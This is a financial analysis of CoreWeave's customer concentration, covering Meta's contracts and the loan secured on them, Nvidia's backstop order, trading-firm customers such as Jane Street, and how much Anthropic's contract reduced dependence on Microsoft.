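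At full delivery, Meta would pay about $5.8 billion a year, more than CoreWeave's 2025 revenue and about four times what Anthropic would pay. CoreWeave was therefore reducing its dependence on Microsoft mainly by relying more on Meta, and Anthropic's contract was too small to change that.

The timing of the two announcements was partly CoreWeave's choice. It had signed the Meta order nine days before announcing it alongside plans to raise $4.25 billion of new debt, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). A large order from a rich customer is good news to give potential lenders. By 14 April, CoreWeave had raised $5.75 billion.

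### The $8.5 billion loan

Meta's orders also lower CoreWeave's borrowing costs, because Meta can clearly afford the fees. Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, and the annual fees at full delivery would be about 4% of that.

A CoreWeave subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, took out a loan on 30 March 2026. CoreWeave (2026) told regulators that the money was mainly for the GPU servers and other equipment needed to fulfil one customer contract. CoreWeave did not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Meta.

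The subsidiary can borrow about $7.5 billion at first. The limit rises to $8.5 billion as the assets reach "stabilization", which presumably means the equipment is running and Meta is paying for it. The subsidiary can draw on the loan until June 2027 and must repay it by 31 March 2032.

The lenders hold the usual collateral, and its most valuable parts are the chips and the right to Meta's payments. The payments matter more because the chips lose value every year. Meta's payments total at least $19 billion, over twice the size of the loan, but the subsidiary also has to pay its running costs out of them.

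The rating agency Moody's rated the loan A3, and DBRS rated it A (low). Both are equivalent to A-minus on the scale that S&P and Fitch use, three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. CoreWeave said it was the first investment-grade loan secured on this kind of computing equipment and a customer contract. The interest rate is either 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate or fixed at about 5.9%.

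Lenders also accepted a fairly thin safety margin. From mid-2027 at the latest, the subsidiary's cash flow must be at least 1.15 times its debt payments, compared with 1.35 times for the August 2026 loan. If debt payments were $1 billion a year, the required margin would be $150 million instead of $350 million.

CoreWeave's parent company usually guarantees its contract-backed loans, but it guarantees this one only against specified "bad acts", a term that in lending normally covers fraud and similar misconduct. Lenders call such a loan non-recourse. If Meta stopped paying and the chips sold for too little to repay the loan, the lenders could not recover the shortfall from the parent or from the fees that Microsoft and OpenAI pay.

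The separation is not complete. Meta pays for a working service that CoreWeave has to provide, so the lenders still depend on CoreWeave staying in business. Even if the subsidiary has not missed a payment, the loan counts as in default if there is a default on certain other debts or if certain "adverse events" affect important contracts, presumably including Meta's. If the subsidiary defaulted, CoreWeave would lose any surplus it had expected from the Meta contract. It might also choose to rescue the subsidiary, because it needs the same banks for its next loan.

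### The April bonds

Two weeks later, on 14 April, CoreWeave issued $1.75 billion of 9.75% bonds due in 2031, and it later raised the total to $2.75 billion. The bonds are unsecured, so holders have no claim on particular chips or on a particular customer's payments, and their repayment depends on the finances of the whole company.

Interest on those bonds is about $268 million a year. The March loan is three times as large but would cost less than twice as much, about $500 million a year, if CoreWeave drew all of it at the fixed rate.

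Meta does not explain the whole difference, because secured debt is nearly always cheaper than unsecured debt. A third deal helps separate the two effects. In May 2026, CoreWeave closed another contract-backed loan, for equipment dedicated to two large customers without investment-grade ratings (CoreWeave, 2026).

| Debt | Amount | Source of repayment | Rating | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March loan | $8.5 billion | Meta's contracts | A3 / A (low) | benchmark + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed |
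| May loan | $3.1 billion | two customers below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | benchmark + 4.50 points |
| April bonds | $2.75 billion | CoreWeave as a whole | | 9.75% fixed |

The May loan cost 2.25 percentage points more than the March one. If that difference also held for fixed rates, a fixed-rate version of the May loan would have cost about 8.15%. On this estimate, having Meta as the customer accounts for about 2.25 points of the 3.85-point gap between the March loan and the bonds, and the collateral and structure of the loan account for the other 1.6. The estimate is rough because the three debts have different maturities and the market may have moved between March and May.

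An interest rate 2.25 points lower saves about $190 million a year on $8.5 billion. CoreWeave probably doesn't keep all of that, because Meta could borrow cheaply and buy the chips itself, so it has good reason to insist on a low rental price. CoreWeave has not named the two customers behind the May loan, but if it financed Anthropic's contract on that loan's terms, each $1 billion borrowed would cost $22.5 million a year more than it does for Meta.

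The March loan became more valuable over the year. CoreWeave can keep drawing on it at the agreed margin until June 2027 if it meets the conditions, whereas its unsecured bonds were yielding about 15% by mid-November.

(CoreWeave also sold convertible notes in April, CoreWeave eventually placing $4 billion of them at only 1.75%. That rate says little about its credit, because the buyers were also paying for the right to convert.)

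### Meta's surplus capacity

Meta is wealthy enough to build its own data centres, which is a drawback for CoreWeave, and it is already doing so on an enormous scale. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that Meta had accumulated 20 gigawatts of capacity and would bring another 14 online over the next few years, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026).

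On 1 July 2026, Griffin and Wagner reported in Bloomberg's *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute* that Meta was forming a business to sell its surplus computing power. According to their unnamed sources, Meta might charge developers for access to AI models it hosts, including its own, or rent out "raw" capacity, as CoreWeave does. Meta declined to comment, and Griffin and Wagner noted that its plans could still change.

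CoreWeave's shares closed 13.9% lower that day, a larger move than their rise on the Anthropic announcement. Meta's shares rose 8.8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). Nebius fell 17%, so investors seem to have been worried about AI cloud providers in general, not only about CoreWeave's contracts with Meta.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already told shareholders in May that selling capacity was "definitely on the table". He said outside companies were asking almost every week, and that some offered to pay more than Meta had paid. Meta had refused so far because it expected to need the capacity itself.

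If other companies were offering Meta a premium, chips were scarce in May, which is good for CoreWeave. Zuckerberg then raised a more worrying possibility, that Meta might one day find it had "overbuilt". Meta would then have little reason to keep renting.

### What the contract protects

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta allows either side to terminate only if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Having too many chips would not entitle Meta to cancel its existing orders. Meta also may not withhold fees or set them off against money that CoreWeave owes it.

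If Meta stopped paying and CoreWeave terminated, Meta would owe all the remaining fees on every order, less whatever CoreWeave earned by renting or selling the chips to someone else. If $10 billion of fees remained and CoreWeave rented the chips to another customer for $6 billion, Meta would owe the other $4 billion and lose the use of the chips. Defaulting would therefore make sense for Meta only if another company valued the chips more than Meta did, in which case CoreWeave would lose nothing.

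The committed fees also shouldn't fall with the market price. If Meta's surplus lowered computing prices, Meta would still owe CoreWeave the agreed amounts until 2031 and 2032.

The agreement bars Meta from renting out CoreWeave's chips without written approval. Meta could easily get around this by moving its own work onto those chips and renting out the ones in its own data centres.

### What it does not protect

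The agreement gives CoreWeave much less protection if it delivers late. Meta could terminate if CoreWeave committed a serious breach and failed to fix it in time, and CoreWeave would have to refund any prepaid fees for the remaining term. CoreWeave isn't liable for delays beyond its control, such as a regional power shortage, but it would earn nothing in the meantime. A customer that is short of chips will usually wait for a late data centre, but one with a surplus might welcome the chance to terminate. In July 2026, CoreWeave had not yet started delivering the new capacity in Meta's $21 billion order.

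The agreement also does not oblige Meta to renew or to order anything more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, calculates that Meta has signed deals for nearly 10 gigawatts since early 2024 and now gets most of its additional capacity from other companies. It expects Meta to sign much larger commitments with CoreWeave and Nebius. That is a good reason to think the fall on 1 July was excessive, at least for the next year or two. But Meta can stop placing new orders much faster than it can cancel its own half-built data centres, so CoreWeave's growth would be among the first things to suffer if Meta cut back.

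Competition from Meta could also hurt CoreWeave's business with its other customers well before Meta's own contracts end. Most of Microsoft's and OpenAI's contracts will probably expire by the end of 2030. If Meta were renting out surplus chips by then, both customers would have another possible supplier when they negotiated renewals.

Zuckerberg has since indicated that he would rather sell AI products than rent out chips. On Meta's results call in late July, he said he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly", according to Fortune (2026). By "intelligence" he meant products such as access to Meta's models and AI agents for businesses. If Meta focused on these products, CoreWeave would face less direct competition from it, but OpenAI and Anthropic would face more, and CoreWeave needs both to earn enough to pay their bills.

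Anthropic has also looked to Meta for computing power. On 17 July the New York Times reported that the two companies were in early talks about a lease worth up to $10 billion over two years, which Anthropic had proposed in June, according to Quartz (2026). CNBC confirmed the talks, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* notes. At $5 billion a year, the lease would be worth more than three times the estimated yearly value of Anthropic's contract with CoreWeave. The companies do not appear to have announced a deal since. But investors who bought CoreWeave's shares in April hoping that Anthropic would order more had reason to be disappointed by the talks.

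## Nvidia and the trading firms: customers that do not sell AI models

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta rent chips from CoreWeave mainly to build and run AI models. If businesses and consumers lost interest in those models, all four would need fewer chips at the same time. A customer that earns its money in other ways would protect CoreWeave from that drop in demand better than another AI company would.

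Some of CoreWeave's customers do not sell AI models. In May 2026, financial firms accounted for almost $10 billion of its backlog, and robotics and simulation companies for just over $1 billion. Nvidia, which makes the chips CoreWeave uses, has an order worth $6.3 billion. Together these make up about a sixth of the mid-2026 backlog, though Nvidia's order is unusual.

### What Nvidia must buy

CoreWeave and Nvidia signed the order on 9 September 2025 under a general agreement from April 2023, according to Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion*. CoreWeave disclosed the order six days later. Varghese (2025) reports that Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to other customers, through 13 April 2032, and that CoreWeave's shares rose 6.9% in early trading on the news.

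Agrawal explained the arrangement on CoreWeave's results call that November. CoreWeave reserves capacity for Nvidia but may interrupt Nvidia's use of it and resell it to someone else. Nvidia pays for whatever CoreWeave does not resell.

Spread evenly, $6.3 billion comes to about $80 million a month. Suppose start-ups rent three-quarters of the capacity at the same price Nvidia would pay, so they pay $60 million a month and Nvidia pays $20 million. If the start-ups' rentals fall by half, their payments drop to $30 million and Nvidia's rise to $50 million, so CoreWeave still collects $80 million.

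The order therefore works as a guarantee, but almost certainly only for the capacity reserved under it. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave could not simply give Nvidia the chips it had installed for OpenAI. Even if it could, Nvidia's order, which averages about $960 million a year, would replace only a fifth of what OpenAI's contracts would bring in at full delivery.

Agrawal said that CoreWeave includes Nvidia's order under the guarantee in its revenue backlog but must exclude the part it expects to resell from remaining performance obligations. At the end of 2025 the backlog was $6.1 billion larger than remaining performance obligations, and Nvidia's order probably explains most of the difference. A rise in Nvidia's payments under this order would mean that CoreWeave was struggling to find other customers.

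The order also doesn't bring in much demand from outside AI. Agrawal said it lets CoreWeave serve smaller customers, "such as high-growth AI labs", that want shorter contracts and can't pay much up front. Lenders would normally be wary of these AI companies, but Nvidia takes on the risk that they leave.

### Supplier, shareholder and customer

Nvidia supplies all of CoreWeave's GPUs and owns part of the company. It reportedly bought $250 million of shares in the March 2025 listing and invested another $2 billion in January 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

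Critics call Nvidia's relationship with CoreWeave circular financing. Nvidia gives CoreWeave money, CoreWeave spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records a sale. If nobody wants to rent the chips, Nvidia may end up renting them itself. They worry that Nvidia's sales, and demand for AI computing in general, look stronger than they would if every buyer had to find its own money.

Nvidia's $2 billion could support a larger amount of spending because CoreWeave borrows most of the cost of its equipment. If lenders provide 75% of the price, as they reportedly do for one class of contract, $2 billion is enough to support $8 billion of purchases. Without borrowing, it would cover about 5% of the $35 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave said in August 2026 it expected to spend on equipment and buildings that year. The guarantee may also help, since Sacra argues that it lets CoreWeave finance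 new capacity earlier.

Nvidia explained the order by saying that the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be in place when needed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). It also pointed to the long lead times for large data centres. Intrator defended the structure on the November 2025 call as "an incredibly disciplined way of financing the compute" for young companies that could not otherwise get it.

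Both explanations are plausible, but neither answers the critics, because Nvidia can have a sensible use for the capacity and still be propping up demand for its own chips. CoreWeave's customer list is a better defence, because most of the money reaching CoreWeave in August 2026 did not originate with Nvidia. Microsoft, by far the largest customer in 2025, and Meta can both pay from their own profits. CoreWeave also described its near-term capacity that month as "effectively sold out", so Nvidia was probably paying for little or none of the capacity that CoreWeave was free to resell.

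The criticism is stronger for 2027. By November 2026 investors were demanding very high interest on CoreWeave's bonds. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Intrator said most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 will come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Intrator did not say how much Nvidia would provide. If Nvidia provides a large share, it will help decide how many of its chips CoreWeave can afford, and CoreWeave will find it even harder to bargain over their price.

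### Jane Street's contract and shares

Jane Street, a trading firm, is better evidence of diversification. On 15 April 2026, five days after the Anthropic announcement, CoreWeave (2026) said that Jane Street, already a customer, had committed about $6 billion to use its platform, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at several sites. The firm trains large models on "massive volumes of noisy data" from financial markets, and it makes money if those models help it trade, whether or not anyone buys chatbot subscriptions.

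The Jane Street contract is nearly as large as the $6.8 billion reported for Anthropic, and the companies themselves disclosed its value. Yet CoreWeave's shares rose only 1.3% that day. Investors who wanted CoreWeave to depend less on AI laboratories should arguably have welcomed Jane Street more than Anthropic. The small rise suggests that investors cared more about growth, or about Anthropic's name, than about a wider mix of customers. CoreWeave sold new shares to Jane Street on the same day, which may also have held the price back.

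Jane Street paid $1 billion for those shares, at $109 each. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $1 billion equity raise* puts the number at 9,174,311, which is less than 2% of the company. The Next Web lists Jane Street among CoreWeave's five largest shareholders, so the firm probably held other shares too, perhaps as part of its ordinary trading.

Jane Street bought its CoreWeave shares at 7% below the previous close, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. The discount was worth about $75 million, or 1.3% of Jane Street's $6 billion contract. The free shares CoreWeave gave OpenAI had been worth about 3% of OpenAI's first contract, so Jane Street's terms were much better for CoreWeave.

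At the October 2026 price of about $62, the shares Jane Street bought would have been worth $570 million, a loss of $430 million if it had kept them all and not hedged. Jane Street still owes its fees in full, but such a loss may make it less keen to buy more CoreWeave shares.

### Other trading firms

Jane Street accounted for $6 billion, or at least three-fifths, of CoreWeave's backlog from financial firms in May, so this new market was less broad than it looked.

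Hudson River Trading, another firm that trades by computer, became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership with CoreWeave for Advanced AI Infrastructure*. On 20 August it signed a much larger agreement, which CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) describes as multi-year and "multi-billion". That implies at least $2 billion, but CoreWeave's chief revenue officer, Jon Jones, declined to give the financial terms, according to Zhitong Finance's *CoreWeave (CRWV.US) receives another order from financial giants*. The firm will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and older B200 chips to research trading strategies and develop models.

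On the August results call, Intrator also named two more trading firms, Flow Traders and IMC, as new customers. CoreWeave gave no values for their contracts, and it does not appear to have updated the $10 billion figure. With Hudson River Trading's new order, the total should be at least about $11 billion, unless CoreWeave had already earned much of the earlier amount.

Trading firms have one reason to keep buying computing power that does not apply to AI laboratories. If one firm's models predict prices slightly better than its rivals' do, it can profit at their expense, so the others have to improve their models or trade less. This competition would continue even if demand for AI models collapsed elsewhere. But only a limited number of firms trade on this scale, and CoreWeave has already signed several of the best-known ones.

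### Robots, diggers and drugs

CoreWeave's robotics and simulation business is much smaller. A backlog of just over $1 billion, earned over five years, would bring in about $200 million a year, less than 2% of the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026.

Some of CoreWeave's customers sell machines and don't depend on AI to survive. The clearest example is Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery. Intrator said in August that Caterpillar would use Vera Rubin chips to train models for autonomous construction equipment. CoreWeave's engineers also work with the carmaker Nissan and the car-parts maker ZF.

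Other companies named on the same call also have ties to the AI industry. Decart develops and sells access to "world models", AI models that simulate environments for robots and other machines. Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent. Leidos, a defence contractor, is working with CoreWeave to supply AI to government agencies, but CoreWeave announced no committed sum.

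Intrator said that many industrial companies also prefer contracts of two or three years to five, and that CoreWeave could not easily serve them until it closed its August loan, the first of its publicly syndicated loans to include shorter contracts. He expects these contracts to earn higher margins, but the loan was expensive. CoreWeave also has to renew these contracts or replace the customers sooner, so while it depends less on the AI laboratories, it is more exposed to the price of computing two or three years later.

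### If spending on AI models fell

The trading firms look the most likely to keep paying. The Next Web puts Jane Street's trading revenue at $20.5 billion. If its contract runs for five years, the fees would average $1.2 billion a year, about 6% of that revenue. Trading firms also often earn more in turbulent markets, which a crash in AI shares would cause.

Jane Street is partly exposed to an AI crash because it invests in the industry as well as renting from it. In April 2026 it was in talks to help lead a funding round of about $1 billion for Fluidstack, another AI cloud provider, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street in Talks to Back Fluidstack at $18 Billion Valuation* (2026). A crash could wipe out much of the value of such investments, but a firm with Jane Street's trading income could probably absorb the loss and still pay for its chips. The greater danger for CoreWeave is that when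 contracts come up for renewal, the trading firms could pay less by renting chips that AI laboratories no longer wanted.

Caterpillar and Nissan would probably honour their contracts too, since the sums are small for them. But they might not renew, because companies often cut experimental projects first when money is tight. The start-ups using Nvidia's reserved capacity would be the first to leave, and Nvidia would then have to pay for the capacity they gave up.

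Nvidia could afford that even though its own sales would be falling at the same time, because $960 million a year is a minor expense for the largest maker of AI chips. The contract obliges it to pay, but nothing in the order obliges it to buy more CoreWeave shares or help finance new data centres. In a slump, CoreWeave could therefore expect to receive the guaranteed fees but still lose the support it was counting on for 2027.

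The table shows estimates of what all these buyers would pay each year once CoreWeave had delivered their capacity. The estimates are based on five-year terms for everyone except Nvidia and a value of $2 billion for Hudson River Trading's August order.

| Buyers | Contracted value | Estimated fees per year |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms, as of May 2026 | almost $10 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Hudson River Trading, August 2026 | at least $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
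| Robotics and simulation companies | just over $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Nvidia, if CoreWeave resold none of its capacity | $6.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total | about $19 billion | $3.6 billion |

CoreWeave forecast interest expense of $860 million to $940 million for the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.6 billion a year at that rate. If every buyer in the table paid in full, their fees would roughly cover the interest, leaving nothing for rent, electricity or repaying the debt.

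## How far concentration has fallen, and how much of the fall is due to Anthropic

CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 67% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 30% a year later. CoreWeave signed Anthropic during that year, but the agreement accounts for at most about 7% of the fall in the concentration index. It probably accounts for much less, because CoreWeave may have delivered little or nothing to Anthropic by September 2026.

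### Customer shares by quarter

CoreWeave (2026) reported two customers above 10% of revenue in the March quarter, at 45% and 20%. Sean gives the revenue shares for the next two quarters from the later filings. The index figures are calculated from those shares.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Customers at 10% or more | Concentration index | Equivalent equal customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $0.98 billion | 72% | 0.52–0.54 | 1.8–1.9 |
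| September 2025 | $1.37 billion | 67% | 0.45–0.48 | 2.1–2.2 |
| March 2026 | $2.08 billion | 45%, 20% | 0.24–0.28 | 3.6–4.1 |
| June 2026 | $2.58 billion | 36%, 26%, 10% | 0.21–0.23 | 4.3–4.8 |
| September 2026 | $3.66 billion | 30%, 24% | 0.15–0.19 | 5.2–6.8 |

The index values are ranges because the customers below 10% are undisclosed. For September 2026, the two disclosed customers contribute 0.30² + 0.24², or 0.148. The other 46% would add almost nothing if it came from hundreds of tiny customers. If it came from four customers just under 10% and one at 6%, it would add 0.044, bringing the index to 0.19.

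In September 2026, CoreWeave had the same index as a company with five to seven customers of equal size, up from about two a year earlier. CoreWeave's customers are far from equal, though. Losing its largest customer would cost it 30% of its revenue, compared with 17% for a company that lost one of six equal customers. Nebius's largest customer accounted for 33% of its revenue in the same quarter.

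Much of the fall in concentration reverses an earlier rise. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* shows that three customers supplied 35%, 21% and 17% of revenue in 2023, which gives an index of 0.20 to 0.22. By this measure, CoreWeave was only slightly more diversified in the September 2026 quarter than in 2023, before Microsoft's orders came to dominate. Its revenue in that quarter was sixteen times its revenue for all of 2023.

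### Microsoft kept paying about the same

The letters in CoreWeave's customer table can change meaning between periods, but the dollar amounts show fairly clearly who Customer A is.

| | September 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | $915 million | $935 million | $927 million | $879 million |
| Customer B | under $137 million | $416 million | $670 million | $1,098 million |
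| All others | $314–450 million | $727 million | $979 million | $1,684 million |

The letters A and B seem to have referred to the same customers during 2026. In the September filing, Customer A accounts for 33% of revenue for the first nine months, or about $2.74 billion, which matches the sum of its amounts for the three quarters. If CoreWeave had swapped the letters in September, the nine-month share would have been about 36%.

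Customer A was Microsoft in 2025, and its share of that year's revenue implies that it paid about $950 million in the fourth quarter. Customer A paid $935 million in the first quarter of 2026. These amounts are so close that the label very likely still refers to Microsoft.

If so, Microsoft's share fell from 67% to 24% although its payments fell by only about 4%. The share fell because CoreWeave added a great deal of revenue from other customers. CoreWeave kept Microsoft as a customer and did not have to find new users for Microsoft's chips.

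Customer B is probably OpenAI. Its payments reached $1.1 billion in the September quarter, close to the $1.17 billion a quarter that OpenAI's three contracts would bring in at full delivery. Meta is the main alternative, but its September 2025 order averages less than $600 million a quarter, and CoreWeave was not due to start delivering Meta's April 2026 order until 2027. Customer B already supplied 20% of revenue before CoreWeave announced the Anthropic agreement, so it can't be Anthropic.

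The bills CoreWeave's customers have yet to pay show a similar shift away from Microsoft. According to CoreWeave, Customer A owed 68% of the total at the end of 2025 and 39% three months later. In March 2026 a third customer owed 22%, although it supplied less than 10% of revenue, perhaps because CoreWeave had billed it in advance. Over short periods, CoreWeave can therefore depend more on a customer for cash than the revenue table suggests.

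### What reduced the index

CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew by $2.3 billion between September 2025 and September 2026. Customer B accounted for between 42% and 48% of that growth. Customers other than Customer B and Microsoft accounted for the rest, and by September 2026 they were together paying more than CoreWeave's total revenue a year earlier.

Customer B's growth reduced the index less than its size might suggest, because Customer B became a large customer itself. If only Microsoft's and Customer B's payments had changed, the index would have fallen from about 0.46 to about 0.36. The growth of the smaller customers lowered it further, to between 0.15 and 0.19, and so accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall.

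This is better diversification than replacing Microsoft with OpenAI would have been. Customers that each contributed less than 10% of revenue together accounted for 46%, so there must have been at least five of them. Some were probably large companies such as Meta, whose order alone could have brought in more than 9% of revenue in some months, and others were much smaller.

Part of the smaller customers' growth may reflect high prices. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's management said prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Customers with older five-year contracts mostly keep their agreed prices, so the increases mainly affect new and short contracts. If prices dropped, revenue from those contracts would shrink first, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's shares of revenue would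 rise again. The effect should be modest, since the index would have been about 0.18 to 0.21 if every customer below the 10% line had paid 20% less.

A more serious objection is that Microsoft's need for CoreWeave's chips depends partly on OpenAI. If Customer B is OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI together supplied 54% of revenue in September 2026. Counting them as one customer raises the index to between 0.29 and 0.34, equivalent to about three equal customers instead of five to seven. This higher index is the better guide to renewals, while the index that counts them separately is more useful for judging payments over the next couple of years.

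### The backlog, and what entered it when

CoreWeave's revenue backlog grew almost ninefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

Each new business figure in the table is an estimate, equal to the change in the backlog plus that quarter's revenue. The true figure would be higher if any contracts were cancelled or reduced.

| End of | Backlog | New business in the quarter | Large contracts probably included |
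|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $15 billion | | |
| March 2025 | $25.9 billion | about $12 billion | OpenAI, $11.9 billion |
| June 2025 | $30.1 billion | about $5 billion | OpenAI, $4.0 billion |
| September 2025 | $55.6 billion | about $27 billion | Meta, $14.2 billion; OpenAI, $6.5 billion; Nvidia, $6.3 billion |
| December 2025 | $66.8 billion | about $13 billion | none announced |
| March 2026 | $99.4 billion | about $35 billion | Meta, $21 billion; Jane Street, $6 billion |
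| June 2026 | about $104 billion | about $7 billion | possibly Anthropic |
| September 2026 | $132.5 billion | about $32 billion | more than $25 billion from unnamed customers |

The June 2025 total comes from CoreWeave's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and the September 2025 total comes from the results CoreWeave (2025) published that November. Equibles' *CRWV · CoreWeave, Inc. · Documents*, an index of company filings, quotes the September 2026 figure.

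The March 2026 backlog almost certainly included Meta's $21 billion April contract. CoreWeave signed it on 31 March, the last day of the quarter, and the backlog grew too little in the June quarter for the contract to have been added then. Jane Street's $6 billion was probably in the March figure too, because CoreWeave (2026) says that relationship expanded in the first quarter.

Investors underestimated the backlog in April. Evercore had put it at nearly $88 billion, including the Meta and Anthropic contracts, but it was already $99.4 billion. CoreWeave had signed roughly $8 billion of business in the March quarter beyond its contracts with Meta and Jane Street.

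It is unclear whether Anthropic's contract entered the backlog in the March or the June quarter. CoreWeave announced it on 10 April but may have signed it in March, as it did with Meta's. New business in each quarter was only just large enough to include a $6.8 billion contract. In the June quarter, the contract would have made up nearly all the new business, yet CoreWeave also reported several other new and expanded customers for that quarter. The March quarter therefore looks slightly more likely.

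The quarterly figures also limit the contract's size to about $8 billion, unless CoreWeave lost other business or spread Anthropic's commitment over both quarters. The backlog's growth over the whole first half of 2026 would have allowed a contract twice as large as the reported $6.8 billion.

The share of CoreWeave's backlog owed by lower-rated AI companies suggests a similar limit. It was less than 30% by May 2026. If that share refers to the March backlog, these companies owed less than $30 billion in total. OpenAI probably owed about $21.5 billion of that, after subtracting what it had already paid, which leaves about $8 billion for Anthropic and all the others. So the $6.8 billion figure is unlikely to be much too low, but it could be too high.

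(Almost all of the March backlog also met the stricter accounting definition, since CoreWeave reported $98.8 billion of remaining performance obligations. The gap between the two measures had been $6.1 billion in December, and Nvidia's guarantee probably explained most of it. CoreWeave may since have resold Nvidia's reserved capacity under firm contracts, or it may have come to expect that Nvidia would pay for more of it.)

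### Each contract's share of the backlog

The largest customer's share of the backlog fell from 85% at the end of 2024 to under 35% a year later. The largest customer probably also changed, from Microsoft to OpenAI, whose unpaid contracts were worth about a third of the backlog in December 2025. By March 2026, Meta had overtaken OpenAI.

| Contracts | Maximum value | Share of March 2026 backlog | Share of September 2026 backlog |
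|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, two orders | $35.2 billion | 35% | 27% |
| OpenAI, three contracts | $22.4 billion | 23% | 17% |
| Anthropic | $6.8 billion (reported) | 7% | 5% |
| Nvidia | $6.3 billion | 6% | 5% |
| Jane Street | $6.0 billion | 6% | 5% |

These percentages are upper limits for the listed contracts because they divide each contract's original maximum value by a backlog that excludes revenue CoreWeave has already earned. If Customer B is OpenAI, it paid $2.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, leaving contracts worth at most about $20 billion, or 15% of the September backlog instead of 17%. If Anthropic's contract was not yet in the March backlog, its share should be calculated from $106.2 billion, which gives 6.4%.

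A customer's total share could still be higher than its row suggests, since it may have other contracts that CoreWeave hasn't announced.

A concentration index for the backlog shows a similar pattern to revenue. At the end of 2024, when one customer made up 85% of the backlog, the index was 0.72 to 0.75, equivalent to 1.3 or 1.4 customers of equal size. At the end of 2025, when no customer was above 35%, it was at most 0.34. A rough estimate for March 2026 is 0.20, equivalent to about five equal customers. This estimate uses the values in the table and assumes that Microsoft still owed about $8.5 billion under its known contracts.

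Customer concentration has fallen, but nearly all of the fall came in 2025. The largest customer's share was about a third in both December and March, though that customer changed from OpenAI to Meta. The change was still an improvement for lenders, because Meta is much more likely to pay.

CoreWeave will earn much of this backlog years from now. It expected to earn 36% of its March 2026 remaining performance obligations within two years, down from 43% for those at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the order in which CoreWeave delivers the capacity will affect each customer's share of revenue. In August, CoreWeave said it had begun delivery on contracts that made up more than half of the June backlog and expected that share to reach two-thirds by the end of the year.

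### The unnamed $25 billion

CoreWeave signed more than $25 billion of net new commitments in the first six weeks of the September quarter, nearly four times the reported value of Anthropic's contract. It mentioned the amount in a footnote to its August results and on the earnings call but didn't name the customers, and no later announcement appears to account for it.

CoreWeave signed about $32 billion of new business in the September quarter of 2026, more than three-quarters of it in those six weeks. That leaves less than $7 billion for the other seven weeks. Hudson River Trading's agreement of 20 August would be part of that remainder.

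CoreWeave's past contracts suggest that one or two very large buyers were responsible. In the September quarter of 2025, three contracts with Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia were worth up to $27 billion combined, about as much as all the new business that quarter. CoreWeave also added about 500 megawatts of contracted electricity supply in the same six weeks of 2026, and its finance chief gave "significant recent wins" as one reason for higher spending on equipment that year. Both facts are consistent with a very large order, but also with several medium-sized ones.

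Meta is an obvious candidate for the buyer, because SemiAnalysis expected it to commit much more to CoreWeave. The buyer could also be Anthropic, which was buying enormous amounts of computing capacity that summer and did not name every supplier in its prospectus. Microsoft or OpenAI could have renewed or expanded its contract. None of this is strong evidence, but the buyer's identity strongly affects concentration.

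| If one customer signed the whole $25 billion | Its maximum share of the September 2026 backlog |
|---|---|
| Meta | 45% |
| OpenAI | 36% |
| Anthropic | 24% |
| A customer with no other contracts | 19% |

If Meta signed all of this block of business, CoreWeave's backlog would depend more on one customer than it did at the end of 2025. If ten companies split it, Meta's share would drop to about 27% and the backlog would be more diversified than ever. The uncertainty about who signed it is much larger than any effect of Anthropic's April contract on concentration.

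### Anthropic's share of the improvement

According to Sean, CoreWeave reported in its filing for the September 2026 quarter that existing customers supplied about 90% of the year's revenue growth. New customers therefore supplied about $230 million, or 6% of that quarter's revenue. If the 90% is rounded to the nearest ten, the amount could be from $115 million to $344 million.

The filing doesn't define "existing". The word most naturally means a customer that was already paying CoreWeave in the same quarter of 2025, which would make Anthropic new. OpenAI would count as existing, although its first direct contract was only eighteen months old by September 2026, so the 90% doesn't mean that CoreWeave's growth came mainly from long-standing customers. If CoreWeave instead counts anyone who was a customer before the latest quarter began, the 90% could include Anthropic's payments, and $230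 million would not be their upper limit. Even then, Anthropic supplied less than 10% of revenue, because it can't be either of the two customers above that share.

If Anthropic was a new customer and paid the whole $230 million, it would account for roughly 7% of the year's fall in the concentration index. The index fell by about 0.30, and without Anthropic's payments it would have ended about 0.02 higher. The largest customer's share would have been 32% instead of 30%.

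That estimate is generous, because Anthropic would have had to share the $230 million with every other new customer, including trading firms and industrial companies. CoreWeave had also promised Anthropic's first capacity only for "later this year", and neither company appears to have said that it arrived before October. If it hadn't, Anthropic contributed nothing to the fall in revenue concentration.

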